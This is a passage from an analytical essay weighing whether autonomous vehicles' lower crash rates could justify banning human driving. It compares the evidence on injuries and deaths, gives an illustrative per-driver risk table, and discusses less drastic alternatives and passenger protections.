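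Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic braking. But in a study of insurance claims that Waymo describes, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years. Newer cars therefore do not seem to explain most of the difference, though an outside group should repeat the study because the insurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

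Who caused the crashes also matters, because a ban would target the danger drivers create for others. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was or might have been the main cause in only ten of the 64. Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off, which had nothing to do with its software. If other drivers cause most of the crashes that Waymos are in, the gap between the danger human drivers create and the danger Waymos create may be even larger than 82%.

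The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in one fatal crash about every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six in 271 million miles, so two more or two fewer deaths would change its estimated rate a great deal. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car.

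Safer cars also do not guarantee safer cities. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 26 road deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, although Waymo had expanded there. These totals are weak evidence about the safety of Waymo's cars, which do only a small part of the city's driving. The article makes a stronger argument that robotaxis may attract people who would otherwise have taken a bus or train. Waymo's figures imply that injuries would rise only if robotaxis drove more than four extra miles for each mile they took over from a human driver. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride probably adds danger, because it does not reduce human driving.

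### The risk one driver adds in a year

Suppose Maria drives 10,000 miles a year on city streets but could make the same trips in a driverless car. The table uses Teoh and colleagues' rates and two guesses. The first is that driverless cars would have 80% fewer fatal crashes, since nobody knows their death rate. The second is that in half of the extra crashes, Maria's driving harms somebody outside her car.

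| | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver, per million miles | 1.49 | 0.022 |
| Driverless car, per million miles | 0.28 | 0.0044 (assumed) |
| Extra crashes from Maria's 10,000 miles | 0.0121 | 0.00018 |
| Extra crashes in which she harms others | 0.006 | 0.00009 |
| Yearly chance | About 1 in 165 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Total for a million drivers like her | About 6,000 | About 90 |

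Over 50 years, Maria would have roughly a 1 in 4 chance of injuring someone in a crash that a driverless car would have avoided, and about a 1 in 230 chance of killing someone. Many of the injuries would be minor. With Waymo's rates instead, which include an estimate of unreported injury crashes, her yearly chance of injuring someone would be about 1 in 65.

A robotaxi also drives empty to reach its passengers. If it drove 4,000 empty miles to provide Maria's 10,000, it would have about 0.39 injury crashes per million miles of her travel, still far below 1.49. Her own skill makes a bigger difference. If she had half as many crashes as the average driver, her yearly chance of injuring someone unnecessarily would fall to about 1 in 430.

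The injury figures are a fairly strong reason for an average driver to switch. The fatality figures could be badly wrong in either direction. If driverless cars turned out to kill as often as human drivers do, Maria would add no risk of death by driving herself, but the injury figures would still be a reason to switch.

### How large the gap has to be

Bhargava and Berkey think even 5 or 10% more risk is significant when it affects a large population. With a 5% gap, driving herself would raise Maria's yearly chance of killing someone by about 1 in 180,000, which hardly seems enough to make her driving wrong. But 200 million drivers like her would cause about 1,100 extra deaths a year, which is clearly a matter for government.

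Both reactions are reasonable, because blaming Maria and changing the law are different decisions. A government can have good reason to reduce a danger even when each person contributes very little to it. But that alone does not justify banning human driving, particularly if a less drastic measure would work as well.

A 5% gap is also too small to measure reliably. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had driven very little there. A government that banned human driving because of an average gap of 5% could easily make some places more dangerous.

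If autonomous cars caused 80% fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers, on all kinds of roads and in all weather, the case for a ban would be much harder to resist. Maria would then need to explain why her wish to drive herself to the supermarket should count for more than her neighbours' safety.

A government could also start a ban with the most dangerous drivers. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* sets several conditions for such a duty, including that the technology greatly reduces the risk to others and does not burden the user excessively. It finds the case strongest for people who drink or have medical conditions that make their driving unusually dangerous. Courts already take licences away from some of these people. If driverless cars were widely available, people who lost their licences could still get to work, so courts could revoke licences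 sooner and with less hardship.

### Cheaper ways to close the gap

If danger to others can justify banning human driving, it should first justify less restrictive measures. A speed limiter prevents drivers from breaking the limit but still lets them steer, choose their route and decide whether to overtake. Sparrow and Howard consider the objection that the public has not demanded limiters, though they would save many lives. They reply that people see a limiter as a restriction but a self-driving car as relief from a chore, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse to use self-driving cars. This may be a good prediction about public opinion, but it does not explain why a government should ban human driving before trying limiters.

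Automatic emergency braking takes away even less, because it acts only when a crash is close. Waymo says it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, but these are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Similarly, the insurance study's figures imply that recent cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than the whole fleet, although people who buy new cars may also drive more carefully.

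Several measures together could do more. Suppose automatic braking prevented an eighth of injury crashes, speed limiters a fifth of the rest, alcohol locks a fifth of what remained, and better training with regular retests a tenth after that. All but the first of these figures are invented. Human drivers' injury crash rate would fall from 1.49 per million miles to about 0.75, closing about 60% of the gap with Waymo. That would still be two to three times Waymo's rate, but the case for a ban would be much weaker.

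Roy's parallel automation might make human drivers almost as safe as the software, if the car could always recognise when its driver was about to hit somebody and prevent it. Such a car would need to see and predict almost as well as a driverless one, so it might not be much cheaper. It would also sometimes have to overrule the driver, and George and colleagues' experiment suggests that people feel less in control when a car works against them. Drivers would still lose less control than they would in a car with no wheel. A driver who values choosing when to overtake may not mind a car that intervenes only when the choice would injure someone.

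Another option is to charge drivers for the extra danger. If a government valued preventing a death at $10 million and an injury crash at $100,000, Maria would owe about $1,500 a year. The money could compensate victims or pay for safer crossings, and people who care little about driving would have a reason to switch to autonomous vehicles. But the charge would let rich people buy their way out of a duty that poorer people had to meet, and it could not compensate a pedestrian who was killed. It would suit a modest safety gap between human and autonomous driving better than a very large one.

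All of these measures could start before driverless cars are available everywhere. Buses and trains could also replace some driving. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. A government that banned driving to save lives but let its bus network decline would have little credibility.

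### What passengers would need after a ban

A ban on human driving would make passengers' other kinds of control more important. Today, a person who dislikes how a robotaxi company treats its passengers can drive instead. After a ban, they might have no alternative, so a company could refuse a destination, add a detour or lock the doors with less risk of losing a customer.

Müller and Gogoll leave open whether passengers should be able to take control in an emergency. Bhargava and Berkey's principle counts against giving them a steering wheel, since passengers would get no practice under a ban and would drive worse as a result. The principle gives much less reason to deny them a way to slow or stop the car. A government that took away the wheel could also guarantee passengers the right to be taken anywhere they could once have driven.
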